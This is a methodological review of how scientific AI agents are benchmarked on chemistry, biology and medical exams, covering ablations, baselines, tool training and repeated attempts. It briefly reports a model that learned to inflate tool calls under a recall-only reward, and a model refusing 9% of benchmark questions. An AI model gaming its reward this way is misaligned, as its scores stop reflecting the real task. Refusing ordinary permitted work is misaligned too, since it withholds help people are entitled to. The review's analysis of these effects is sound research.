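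The passages come from 2,388 papers that Tang and colleagues selected from 10,876 as the best matches for a list of biology and chemistry topics. Only 359 of the selected papers are on chemistry. Tang and colleagues had a language model summarise each paper in about three points. They selected papers only by topic, so the collection could include papers that exam questions are based on.

### The gain depends on the exam and the base model

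Tang and colleagues also tested Eigen-1 on 92 hard biology questions from SuperGPQA and on TRQA, a set of 172 multiple-choice questions about biological research. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the gain in whole percentage points. All results use DeepSeek-V3.1 as the base model.

| Exam | DeepSeek alone | SciMaster | Eigen-1 | Gain from Eigen-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE Bio/Chem Gold | 13.4 | 34.9 | 48.3 | +35 |
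| SuperGPQA, hard biology | 66.3 | 66.3 | 69.6 | +3 |
| TRQA | 43.6 | 51.7 | 54.7 | +11 |

On SuperGPQA, Eigen-1 answered only three more questions correctly than DeepSeek did alone, and SciMaster showed no gain. DeepSeek could already answer two-thirds of these questions, which left far less room for improvement than on HLE. A 35-point gain on HLE is therefore a poor guide to how much the same workflow will add on another graduate-level exam.

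SciMaster gained 21.5 points over DeepSeek on HLE Bio/Chem Gold, so an existing workflow could already produce about three-fifths of Eigen-1's gain. However, this depended on the base model. When Tang and colleagues ran SciMaster on GPT-4.1, its score fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, lower than DeepSeek's score without any workflow. Two other agents in their comparison also used GPT-4.1. Biomni, a biomedical agent with a large collection of specialised tools, scored 10.7%, and AutoGen, a general-purpose system, scored 7.4%. These scores are weak evidence of either workflow's quality, since SciMaster did about as badly on the same model. Their gains can't be calculated because the comparison has no score for GPT-4.1 alone.

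Eigen-1 led Grok-4 by 18.1 points and GPT-5 by 25.5, but those models answered alone, so the gaps reflect differences in both base model and effort. The comparison dates from 2025 and doesn't show whether Eigen-1 would still beat a current model.

### Separating the parts of Eigen-1

The ablations show where most of the 34.9 points came from. The table combines two sets of results from Tang and colleagues on the 149 questions. "Refinement and scoring" means steps 3 and 4 of the workflow. A dash marks a figure they do not report.

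| Access to the papers | Refinement and scoring | Accuracy (%) | Tokens (thousands) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 25.3 | 484 | 43 |
| None | Yes | 34.5 | – | – |
| Agents search the collection | No | 41.4 | 471 | 95 |
| Agents search the collection | Yes | 48.5 | 461 | 95 |
| Monitor inserts passages | No | 40.3 | 230 | 53 |
| Monitor inserts passages | Yes | 48.3 | 219 | 53 |

The configuration that scored 25.3% already had five proposers with web search, plus correction and a ranker. Tang and colleagues nevertheless label it as having no external knowledge, and say its score highlights how little a model can do with what it learned in training. DeepSeek scored 13.4% using only its own knowledge. The other 11.9 points came from web search, repeated attempts, correction and selection together, and no experiment separates their effects.

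Web search probably contributed only a small part. In a supplementary test, DeepSeek-V3.1 with web browsing but no other agents scored 11.2%, and the related model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 10.7% to 16.8% with browsing. The browsing scores may come from a subset of the exam, which makes them hard to compare with the rest. They match 12 and 18 correct answers out of 107, but no whole number of correct answers out of 149.

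Letting the agents search the paper collection raised accuracy by another 16.1 points, to 41.4%, the largest increase from any single change. Refinement and scoring then added 7.1 points. Papers and refinement seem to help largely independently. Refinement and scoring add 7 to 9 points with or without papers, and papers add 14 to 16 with or without refinement. Removing refinement alone from the full system lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, and removing the scoring loop lowers it by 4.6. These differences amount to about five and seven questions, few enough that chance could have affected them.

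The monitor let the system use fewer tokens and steps but didn't raise its score. Without the monitor, querier and injector, the system scored 48.5% instead of 48.3%, but it generated 461,000 tokens instead of 219,000 and took nearly twice as many steps. The agents evidently still had access to the papers in this test, since accuracy without any papers was only 34.5% and the prompt for the refinement step includes an instruction to search the collection before doing anything else.

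The results support only part of the argument about a tool tax. Searching the papers through tool calls more than doubled the number of steps, from 43 to 95, but it didn't increase token use, which was slightly higher without the papers. The monitor roughly halved token use even compared with the system that had no papers to search, so it can't have saved those tokens just by replacing paper searches. Perhaps the notes resolved doubts that the model would otherwise have gone over at length. The token counts also include only the text the system generated, not what the monitor had to read.

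There is also no sign that the interruptions harmed accuracy overall, although they may have spoiled individual answers, such as the one about population size. This is some evidence against Yu and colleagues' overload hypothesis. But Eigen-1 differs from ChemToolAgent in many ways, and it has several chances to repair a solution that a search has disrupted.

### The role of the papers

The system in *SciMaster* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) resembles Eigen-1 without the paper collection. It has five solvers with web search, critics that correct each solution, rewriters that see all five solutions, and a selector. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as its base model, it scored 34.9% on HLE Bio/Chem Gold, while Eigen-1 without papers scored 34.5%. Eigen-1 therefore leads SciMaster only when it has the papers. SciMaster might do about as well as Eigen-1 with the same collection, but the comparison doesn't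 include that test.

Tang and colleagues conclude instead that the gains come mainly from Eigen-1's design, not from specialised papers. They base this on a run with a second collection, made from the abstracts of 14,731 papers in 148 subject areas. Eigen-1 scored 45.6% with it, only 2.7 points less than with the biology and chemistry papers. This shows that the system doesn't depend on a carefully chosen collection, but not that retrieval is unimportant, because accuracy was still 11 points higher than with no papers.

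It is surprising that papers from such a wide range of fields help so much on biology and chemistry questions. Part of the reason may be that some of the questions depend on other fields. The one about pollinators, for example, depends on what image classifiers can do, which a computer science paper might well explain. The interruption itself may also help, because a note that begins "Wait a minute" could prompt the model to reconsider a point it was unsure about. Inserting irrelevant notes in the same places would help to separate these explanations.

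Papers were more useful here than chemistry databases were to ChemToolAgent, apparently because HLE questions more often require a fact that the model lacks or misapplies. Tang and colleagues found reasoning errors in 93% of the failed solutions and knowledge errors in 89%, with most solutions containing both. ChemToolAgent's errors on MMLU-Chemistry were mostly reasoning errors.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether agreement among the five proposers indicates that an answer is right. A model rated both agreement and accuracy from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by about 0.85 for each unit of agreement on reasoning questions, and by 0.37 on questions that mainly require looking something up. The smaller increase suggests that a ranker should put less trust in agreement on lookup questions. Tang and colleagues conclude that these questions benefit from a variety of answers, but the result doesn't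 suggest that disagreement helps, because accuracy still rose with agreement.

### SciMaster, one stage at a time

Chai and colleagues built SciMaster from copies of a single agent called X-Master. They ran it on DeepSeek-R1, which doesn't reliably follow instructions to call tools, so their program writes the first lines of the model's reasoning. These lines state, in the first person, that the model can use outside resources and will write Python code whenever it needs them. When code appears in the reasoning, the program runs it and inserts the result, and the model continues. The code can do calculations, search the web or extract information from a page. On average, a solver used tools three times per question.

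Chai and colleagues tested the system on 2,518 text-only questions from HLE and averaged the results of three runs. They added the stages one at a time and kept the same base model, so the table shows what each stage contributed.

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 17.7 |
| With tools (solver) | 21.1 |
| With critics | 25.0 |
| With rewriters | 30.6 |
| With a selector | 32.1 |

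Tools added 3.4 of the 14.4 points, and the later stages added the other 11. The critics and rewriters could also use tools, so some of those 11 points may come from further searching. Still, a single agent with web search and Python did only slightly better than the model alone, which is consistent with the small effect of browsing in Tang and colleagues' supplementary test.

The rewriters seem to need several different solutions to work from. When Chai and colleagues ran only one solver and passed its solution through the later stages, accuracy was 25.5%. With five solvers and critics but no rewriting or selection, it was 25.0%. After rewriting, all five solutions were correct on many more questions. The selector can't improve on those, which helps explain why it added only 1.5 points.

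The ranking of SciMaster and Eigen-1 also depends on who ran the test. Chai and colleagues, who developed SciMaster, report that it scored 67.4% on 172 multiple-choice TRQA questions and that a single X-Master agent scored 62.1%. Tang and colleagues, who developed Eigen-1, tested both systems on the same number of TRQA questions and report 54.7% for Eigen-1 and 51.7% for SciMaster. Chai and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the base model, while Tang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1. The two groups may also have set up or marked the test differently.

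Chai and colleagues' comparison with Biomni has a similar weakness. SciMaster scored 27.6% on HLE's biology and medicine questions and Biomni scored 17.3%, but SciMaster was tested on all 222 text-only questions, while Biomni was tested on questions its developers had selected. The difference in scores could come from the questions, the base models or the workflows.

### Changing the model inside the workflow

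*S1-NexusAgent* (Pang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much Biomni depends on its base model. It lists the scores that Biomni's developers reported on Biomni-Eval1, a set of ten kinds of biomedical task, such as finding the gene responsible for a patient's disease. The Biomni agent scored 31.8% with the small model Qwen3-8B, 54.6% with GPT-5 and 55.7% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

S1-NexusAgent has two main parts, a planner and an executor. The planner breaks the task into pieces. The executor writes and runs code for each piece, retrying when something fails, and returns the results to the planner, which then chooses the next step. The agent has access to thousands of scientific tools but loads only those that seem relevant to the task.

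S1-NexusAgent scored 76.1% on Biomni-Eval1 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, about 20 points more than Biomni did with the older Claude 4 Sonnet. With Qwen3-8B, the only untrained base model the two agents share, S1-NexusAgent scored 33.6% and Biomni 31.8%. Pang and colleagues call this 1.8-point gain a substantial improvement over a "non-agent baseline", but their table lists the baseline as the Biomni agent. Adding a planner while keeping everything else the same seems to help somewhat more. With a version of Qwen3-8B trained for scientific work, the executor scored 39.0% alone and 42.4% with the planning loop.

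They also tested the system on ChemBench. The table gives overall scores and scores on two of the nine subject areas. The preference questions ask which of two molecules a chemist would rather pursue.

| System | Overall | Toxicity and safety | Chemical preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 61 | 44 | 59 |
| GPT-4o in a ReAct loop | 51 | 37 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 66 | 48 | 59 |
| S1-NexusAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.1 | 75.1 | 51.7 |
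| S1-NexusAgent, Qwen3-8B as executor | 61.5 | 69.8 | 38.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 66 | 48 | 60 |
| S1-NexusAgent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86.1 | 77.2 | 84.2 |

Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with the much smaller Qwen3-8B as the executor lowered the agent's score by 10.6 points, to below that of DeepSeek-V3.1 answering alone. The planner and large set of tools couldn't make up for a weak executor, which handles most of the task.

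The gains over the base models are less certain, because Pang and colleagues took the base-model scores from the ChemBench leaderboard, which had older versions of the models. The increase from 66% to 86.1% with Claude therefore reflects both the workflow and the change from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4.5. Results on the preference questions suggest that the newer model accounts for a good part of the increase. On these questions, the DeepSeek agent scored 7 points below the older DeepSeek model alone, while the Claude agent scored 24 points above the older Claude. The workflow is more likely to have contributed to the large gains on toxicity and safety, since they appear with both models and remain after the switch to the small executor. Pang and colleagues attribute these gains to retrieval.

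GPT-4o is the only model in the table scored both alone and inside a workflow. The ReAct loop lowered its overall score by 10 points, and ChemToolAgent similarly lowered its scores on MMLU-Chemistry and GPQA. A specialised model can also come close to the best agent on its own. Intern-S1, which was trained for science, scored 83.4% on ChemBench.

### An Olympiad agent without a chemistry score

*SciAgent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one of the most elaborate workflows for exam chemistry. A coordinator identifies each problem's subject and difficulty and sends it to a specialised group of agents. The chemistry group has seven agents, including one that recognises molecules in text or images, one that checks SMILES strings and one that recalls chemical principles. They take turns in a ReAct loop until they converge on a solution that passes review. The base model is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

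Li and colleagues report that SciAgent achieved gold-medal scores in mathematics and physics, including 36 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also tried it on the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad and on chemistry questions from HLE, and say the tests confirm that the system generalises across sciences. But they give no chemistry score for either exam. Their evidence is a worked example in which the system reaches what they call a plausible molecular structure, and they acknowledge that the chemistry agents have not reached gold-medal level.

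They explain that the Chemistry Olympiad doesn't publish individual contestants' scores, so they had no human results for comparison. This rules out a claim about medals, but they could still have measured what the workflow adds by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the same problems without the other agents and marking both sets of answers in the same way.

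## When tool use is trained into the model

Eigen-1 and SciMaster left their language models unchanged, so anyone could remove the workflow and test DeepSeek alone. The developers of many other agents have trained the model itself to search and run code, often through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Switching off the tools then leaves the trained model, which may still give better answers than the original. A comparison of "agent against base model" could use either the original model or the trained model without tools as the baseline, and the two can give very different gains.

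### How a model learns to search

Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent that Alibaba released in 2025, runs a ReAct loop and can search the web and Google Scholar, open pages, run Python and read files. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Tongyi Lab trained it, starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained to predict text.

The lab first continued the text prediction on a large quantity of artificial examples of agent behaviour, such as plans, reasoning about tool outputs and choices between possible next steps. Next, the model learned to imitate complete solutions, including the tool calls, that strong open models had written. Reinforcement learning came last. The model attempted each question several times with its tools and received a reward R of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Training then used each attempt's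 advantage,

A = R − (average reward of the attempts at that question)

Suppose two of five attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.4, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.6 and each wrong one has −0.4. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so the lab removed questions that the model always or never solved.

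Because the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces both the reasoning and the searches in a successful attempt. Practice with tools can therefore also improve answers without them. The lab credits its agent's improvement on general exams to search and Python, but it compared the trained agent with tools to the base model without tools, so some of the improvement may have come from the training.

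### Splitting a 12-point gain

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, Tongyi DeepResearch without web search, and Tongyi DeepResearch with web search on the 149 questions of HLE Bio/Chem Gold and on five medical exams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the two differences in percentage points.

| Exam | Questions | Qwen3 | Tongyi, no search | Tongyi with search | Training | Search |
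|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE Bio/Chem Gold | 149 | 12.75 | 15.44 | 24.83 | +2.7 | +9.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 21.80 | 28.45 | 40.61 | +6.7 | +12.2 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 67.45 | 73.15 | 76.17 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 70.27 | 72.47 | 87.34 | +2.2 | +14.9 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 83.58 | 89.00 | 91.28 | +5.4 | +2.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 89.72 | 91.96 | 94.86 | +2.2 | +2.9 |

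On the HLE questions, the three scores correspond to 19, 23 and 37 correct answers. Training accounts for 2.7 points (four questions) of the 12.1-point gain and search for 9.4 points (14 questions), though the agent may have found some of those 14 answers on the web. Four questions are too few to show that training helped on this exam. But Tongyi without search beat Qwen3 on all six exams, and on MedXpertQA the difference was about 163 questions, so its advantage is unlikely to be just luck.

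The label "training" needs two qualifications. Wang and colleagues disabled only web search, so the agent may still have used Python, which could account for part of the 2.7 points. They also seem to have started from a different Qwen3 than the Tongyi Lab did. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes both pretrained models and post-trained ones, which were trained further to reason and to suit users' preferences. The lab built Tongyi on the pretrained version, but the name Qwen3-30B-A3B normally refers to the post-trained one. If Wang and colleagues started from the post-trained version, the 2.7 points are the difference between two ways of training the same pretrained model, and don't measure what Tongyi's training added to it.

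Even with the right baseline, the split would depend on the order in which the parts are added. There are two ways to get from the original model to the trained agent with search:

total gain = (trained − original) + (trained with search − trained)

total gain = (original with search − original) + (trained with search − original with search)

The table uses the first. The second requires a score for Qwen3 with search, which the comparison doesn't include. Suppose Qwen3 with search had answered 27 of the 149 questions correctly. Search would then account for a gain of eight questions (5.4 points) and training for ten (6.7 points). If search had instead lowered the untrained model's score to 16 correct answers, search would account for −2.0 points and training for 14.1.

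The order matters because much of what Tongyi learned was how to search. That skill doesn't help until the agent has a search engine, so its benefit is counted under whichever part is added last. In the table that part is search, and its 9.4 points include the benefit of training the model to search. Someone who connects a search engine to an ordinary model of the same size shouldn't expect to gain as much.

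### Baselines that already contain an agent

A developer may start from an agent that another developer has already trained. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes an agent that delegates parts of a task to subagents, and its developers call Tongyi DeepResearch their "base model". A gain over that baseline excludes what Tongyi's own training contributed. To isolate the effect of their training data, the developers also used it to train a Qwen3 model with no special preparation for deep research. That version scored 66.5% on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. This is a cleaner test of the data, but measuring the gain would still require the Qwen3 model's score in the same workflow before this training.

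Some models have no earlier version that is free of agent training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes that the coding models Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 all went through a middle stage of training on hundreds of billions of tokens, including records of agents at work. This stage comes before post-training, so a "base" model released after it has already learned something about using tools. The same paper found that quick measurements on base models did not reliably predict how well they would do after post-training, so its researchers gave every candidate identical further training before comparing them. To isolate the value of tool training on science exams, researchers could similarly train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with tools and one without, then test both copies with and without tools.

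### Tree search over chemistry tools

Chemistry researchers have also trained models to use tools. In *CheMatAgent*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled 137 tools for chemistry and materials science and wrote an accompanying benchmark, ChemToolBench. Its hardest chemistry questions need several tool calls, and each call may depend on an earlier result. In one, the agent has to find the PubChem identifier and then the molecular weight of (5-bromo-2-methoxyphenyl)methanol. It looks up the identifier, 612298, and passes it to a second tool, which returns 217.06 g/mol.

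A language model wrote the benchmark's questions to fit chains of tool calls it had already put together, so they are not exam questions, and tools help almost by design. The benchmark is useful here because it includes scores for the same small models before and after training.

CheMatAgent divides the work between a planning model that picks the next tool and an execution model that fills in the inputs. Instead of committing to one sequence of calls, it explores a tree of possible sequences. At each point, the planner proposes several next calls, and a third model estimates how promising each one is. The program chooses which call to explore by calculating

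score = V + C × √(ln N / (1 + n))

where V is the estimated value of the call, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has reached this point in the tree, and C sets the weight on exploration. Suppose C is 1 and N is 10. A call with a value of 0.8 that the search has tried nine times scores 1.28, while one with a value of 0.6 that it has tried once scores 1.67. The search therefore explores the second call, in case the estimate was too low. When a sequence reaches an answer, a fourth model grades it, and the program uses the grade to update the values of all the calls that led there.

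Wu and colleagues tested the system on 200 of the multi-step chemistry questions. The pass rate is the percentage of final answers that a model judge accepted. For Llama-3.1-8B, they report something close to all four combinations of training and search:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Without tree search | With tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained planner | 15.0 | 29.2 |
| Trained planner | 55.0 | 72.3 |

Training adds a similar amount whether it comes before tree search (40.0 points, about 70% of the total gain) or after it (43.1 points, about 75%). The comparison is imperfect because the system that scored 29.2% had an untrained planner but a trained execution model. Tree search helped the commercial models, which had no extra training, much less. GPT-4o-mini rose from 58.0% to 62.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 57%.

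### One model instead of four

Tree search uses a lot of compute because every question needs many calls to several models. *One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept CheMatAgent's tools and 200 test questions but replaced its four models with a single one that reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it answers.

Training had two stages. In a supervised warm-up, the model learned to reproduce correct sequences of calls, each ending in a full answer. In reinforcement learning, it made five attempts at each question, and a program compared its tool calls with the reference sequence. The reward was based on

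F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the model's calls that are in the reference sequence, and recall is the share of the reference calls that the model made. Precision turned out to be essential. When Dariani and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the model learned to make about 18 calls per question, although the reference sequences averaged about three. It ran out of calls before answering 97% of the questions. A model that makes 18 calls to cover three correct ones has a perfect recall of 1 but an F1 of only 0.29.

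The table shows the pass rates, with CheMatAgent's for comparison.

| System | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, in CheMatAgent's test | 22.5 | 15.0 | – |
| Untrained, in the new workflow | 54.0 | 24.5 | 53.0 |
| Warm-up only | 65.5 | 69.5 | 65.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 60.0 | 62.5 | 57.0 |
| Warm-up, then reinforcement learning | 68.5 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
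| CheMatAgent with its best tree search | 67.3 | 72.3 | – |

In the first two rows, the same untrained Qwen-2.5-7B scored 22.5% in one workflow and 54.0% in the other, so the fully trained model's gain is either 46.0 or 14.5 points, depending on the baseline. Formatting may explain much of the difference. In CheMatAgent's test, software could read only about half of Qwen's tool calls. A model that fails for this reason may know enough chemistry but need a clearer prompt.

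Llama's results show the order effect. Reinforcement learning by itself raised its pass rate by 38.0 points, but after the warm-up it lowered the pass rate by 5.5 points. The reward checked the tool calls but not the final answer. In the second stage, Llama's choice of tools improved slightly, with F1 rising from 94.8% to 95.9%, while its answers got worse. The warm-up alone was the simplest training method and worked best for Llama, coming within three points of tree search.

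According to the paper's subtitle, a single model trained by reinforcement learning "outperforms tree search". This is true for tool selection with both models that the two studies share. On final answers, tree search is 8.3 points ahead with Llama, and the single model is only 1.2 points ahead with Qwen. The Qwen lead is doubtful because the tree-search score, 67.32%, is not possible for one run on 200 questions. The score may cover fewer questions or average several runs.

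Both studies tested the models only with tools, so they can't show whether the training also made the models better at chemistry without tools, the way Tongyi's training may have improved its unaided answers.

### Frontier models with and without tools

Developers of the leading models often report HLE scores both with and without tools. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects the tool-assisted scores from the developers' own reports. The table pairs these with the same models' scores without tools. It leaves out "heavy" versions that work on a question several times in parallel. The last column shows the gain from tools as a percentage of the questions the model missed without them.

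| Model | Released | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain | Share of misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 25.4 | 38.6 | 13.2 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46.9 | 54.7 | 7.8 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16% |
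| Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | June 2026 | – | 64.5 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | – | 70.0 | – | – |

The scores without tools come from secondary accounts. Grok 4's score is from Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview's is from a web page titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*, and Opus 4.8's is from the technology site All Things How. The scores for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are from BestHub's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks*, which doesn't state whether the models had tools. The models probably didn't, since both scores are well below the ones on Zoom AI's list.

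LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 70.0%, a score its developer, Moonshot, reported at maximum effort. For Fable 5, the 9-point difference between Anthropic's 64.5% and the 55.5% in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* reflects refusals and the use of a second model as well as the effect of tools. In Artificial Analysis' test, the older Opus 4.8 answered when Fable 5 refused, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions. Fable 5's safeguards block some biology requests, so the refusals may be concentrated in the subjects most relevant to this report.

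In every complete row, both scores come from the same trained model, so the gain shows what the tools add to that model, not what tool training contributed. If the training also improved the model's unaided answers, it raised both scores and may have made the gain smaller. A model with tools can also have more time to work on each question. With tools, Mythos Preview could search the web, run code and process up to 3 million tokens per question.

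These scores are for the whole exam, and chemistry, biology and medicine make up only 18% of it. Scores on that part can be different. Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 32.9% on HLE's text-only questions in its developers' test, but Wang and colleagues measured 24.8% on the 149 biology and chemistry questions. The two tests took place at different times, so the subjects may not explain the whole difference.

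Developers have begun to treat HLE as a test of agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, lists the exam under "Agentic search" rather than with the tests of scientific reasoning.

### Headroom

Grok 4 gained 13.2 points from tools and Opus 4.8 gained 8.1, which could suggest that tools matter less to newer models. But Grok 4 missed about 75% of the questions without tools and Opus 4.8 only about 50%, so Opus 4.8 had less room to improve. The last column of the table allows for this by calculating

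share recovered = (score with tools − score without tools) / (100 − score without tools)

By this measure, tools helped all five models about equally, recovering 15–18% of the missed questions. This is a net figure because tools can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Five models from three developers are too few to establish a rule, but these results show no sign that tools have become less useful on this exam.

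GPQA leaves little room for tools to improve scores. Opus 4.8 scores 93.6% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Opus 4.7, according to All Things How. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists the same score for GPT-5.5 on GPQA. A model with that score misses about 13 of the 198 Diamond questions. If tools recovered 16% of those, as they did for Opus 4.8 on HLE, the model would gain two questions, or one percentage point. A gain that small could occur by chance even if the tools didn't help.

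A small raw gain can represent a large reduction in errors, as the medical exams show. Search added 9.4 points to Tongyi's score on HLE Bio/Chem Gold and only 2.9 points on the medical subjects of MMLU, but it eliminated 11% of Tongyi's errors on HLE and 36% on MMLU. The higher share doesn't mean that search improved the agent's reasoning more on MMLU, because some of the MMLU gain came from leaked answers and HLE questions are much harder to look up.

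## Unequal effort: attempts, tokens and prompts

Even when an agent and its baseline run on the same trained model, the agent usually uses far more computation on each question. Eigen-1 generated about 219,000 tokens, apparently per question, while its base model, DeepSeek, had a limit of 64,000. Tang and colleagues write that Eigen-1 reached 48.3% under "compute-matched settings", but their token counts only compare versions of Eigen-1, not Eigen-1 with DeepSeek answering alone. Some of the gain over DeepSeek could therefore come from the additional computation.

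Attempts and tokens are the easiest differences to count. One side may also have a higher reasoning setting, a longer time limit, a more carefully tuned prompt, worked examples or a newer base model. Some of these can change a score as much as a set of tools can. Five worked examples turned ChemToolAgent's loss with Claude into a gain. In 2024, the published GPQA Diamond score for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 65%, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. Prompts now make little difference to reasoning models on simple tests like GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, but they can still matter a lot in agent tests. Careful prompting is therefore likely to help the agent more than the baseline.

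### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt. A majority of five attempts is right when at least three of them are, which has the probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, would raise the score from 60% to 68% without tools or communication between attempts. If each attempt has only a 40% chance of being correct, voting would lower the score to 32%. On an exam with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model would score 50% with or without voting.

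When there are many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, with enough samples, the vote goes to the answer the model gives most often. This limits how much voting could improve DeepSeek's score of 13.4% on HLE Bio/Chem Gold, because voting can correct a wrong single attempt only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other.

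Pass@5 is more generous, because one correct attempt in five is enough. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a system with a pass@1 of p would have

pass@5 = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

For Eigen-1's 48.3%, this gives 96%. The table compares the predicted and reported percentages on all three of its exams.

| Exam | Pass@1 | Predicted pass@5 | Reported pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
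| HLE Bio/Chem Gold | 48.3 | 96.3 | 61.7 |
| SuperGPQA, hard biology | 69.6 | 99.7 | 78.3 |
| TRQA | 54.7 | 98.1 | 79.1 |

The predictions are much too high because successes cluster on the same questions. Eigen-1's 61.7% on HLE Bio/Chem Gold means that it solved 92 questions at least once and missed the other 57 every time. If it averaged 48.3% per attempt, its success rate on those 92 questions was about 78%. Trying again helps with questions a system sometimes gets right, but apparently not with most of the rest. Some of the clustering could also come from the workflow. If the five "attempts" are the five candidate solutions from a single run, they aren't independent, because each is refined using the others.

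One system's pass@5 is not comparable with another's pass@1. Pass@5 counts a question as correct if any of five attempts matches the answer key, but a user with a new problem has no key to identify the correct attempt. On a four-option exam, random guessing scores 25% at pass@1 and 76% at pass@5. Tang and colleagues clearly label Eigen-1's 61.7% as pass@5, but they list it in the same table as other models' single-attempt scores. Given five attempts, DeepSeek alone could score from 13% to 51%. The upper figure assumes equally hard questions and independent attempts.

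### Three controls

The most important control for a multi-agent workflow is the same base model with majority voting, given equal resources. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison could match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. Matching all six is impossible, so researchers should choose which ones to match before they see the results.

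The agents and the voting baseline don't always have to use exactly equal resources. If the comparison is meant to show that cooperation helps, the baseline has to use at least as much of the chosen resources as the agents. But a baseline that uses less can still show that cooperation doesn't beat voting, as long as it scores at least as high as the agents.

Counting calls understates the cost of cooperation because agents have to read one another's answers. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers before writing its next one. The debate uses as many tokens as

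KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent samples, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls. If r is 0.2, the extra reading costs as much as another eight samples, so the fair comparison is a vote of 23.

Tang and colleagues did not include a voting baseline, but their ablations suggest that generating more text explains only part of Eigen-1's gain. The full system scored 23 points higher than the version without papers, refinement or scoring, and generated less than half as many tokens.

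A second control is the same workflow with its tools disabled, which measures what the tools add. Liu and colleagues ran this control on all 14 models in *Crucible* and found that the scores were much closer together without tools. The models that did best with tools also tended to gain the most from them. Part of the gap between the models therefore came from differences in skill with chemical software, which a test without tools would not have measured.

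Disabling tools in stages can show which ones matter. *AgentHop* (2026) tests whether agents can answer questions by following citations from one scientific paper to another. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 48.6% without tools, 79.3% with everything except keyword search, and 82.5% with the full set. Keyword search added only 3.2 points, but the agent could already find most papers by following references. It might have added much more as the only tool.

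The third control is equal tuning. Developers tend to spend more time on their own system than on its baseline, which may be one reason why results shrink when someone else runs the test. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a multi-agent method that was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in its developers' own paper and 2.4 points behind in a later audit. Such comparisons would be more trustworthy if both sides received the same number of practice questions and the same amount of prompt work.

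### Single and multiple agents at equal budgets

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) made an early case for controlling costs, using the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. One simple baseline reran GPT-4, with slightly more randomness each time, whenever the code failed the example tests supplied with the problem. It solved 93.2% of the problems for $2.45 in total. More elaborate agents did no better, and some cost far more. A science exam has no example tests, so retrying a question still requires a vote or a model judge to choose an answer.

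Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 cases where a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a stronger baseline that used several independent samples. In 53 of these cases, the advantage disappeared against the stronger baseline. Most of those 53 systems had beaten the single answer by a margin small enough to be chance. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so this proportion may not hold for multi-agent research in general.

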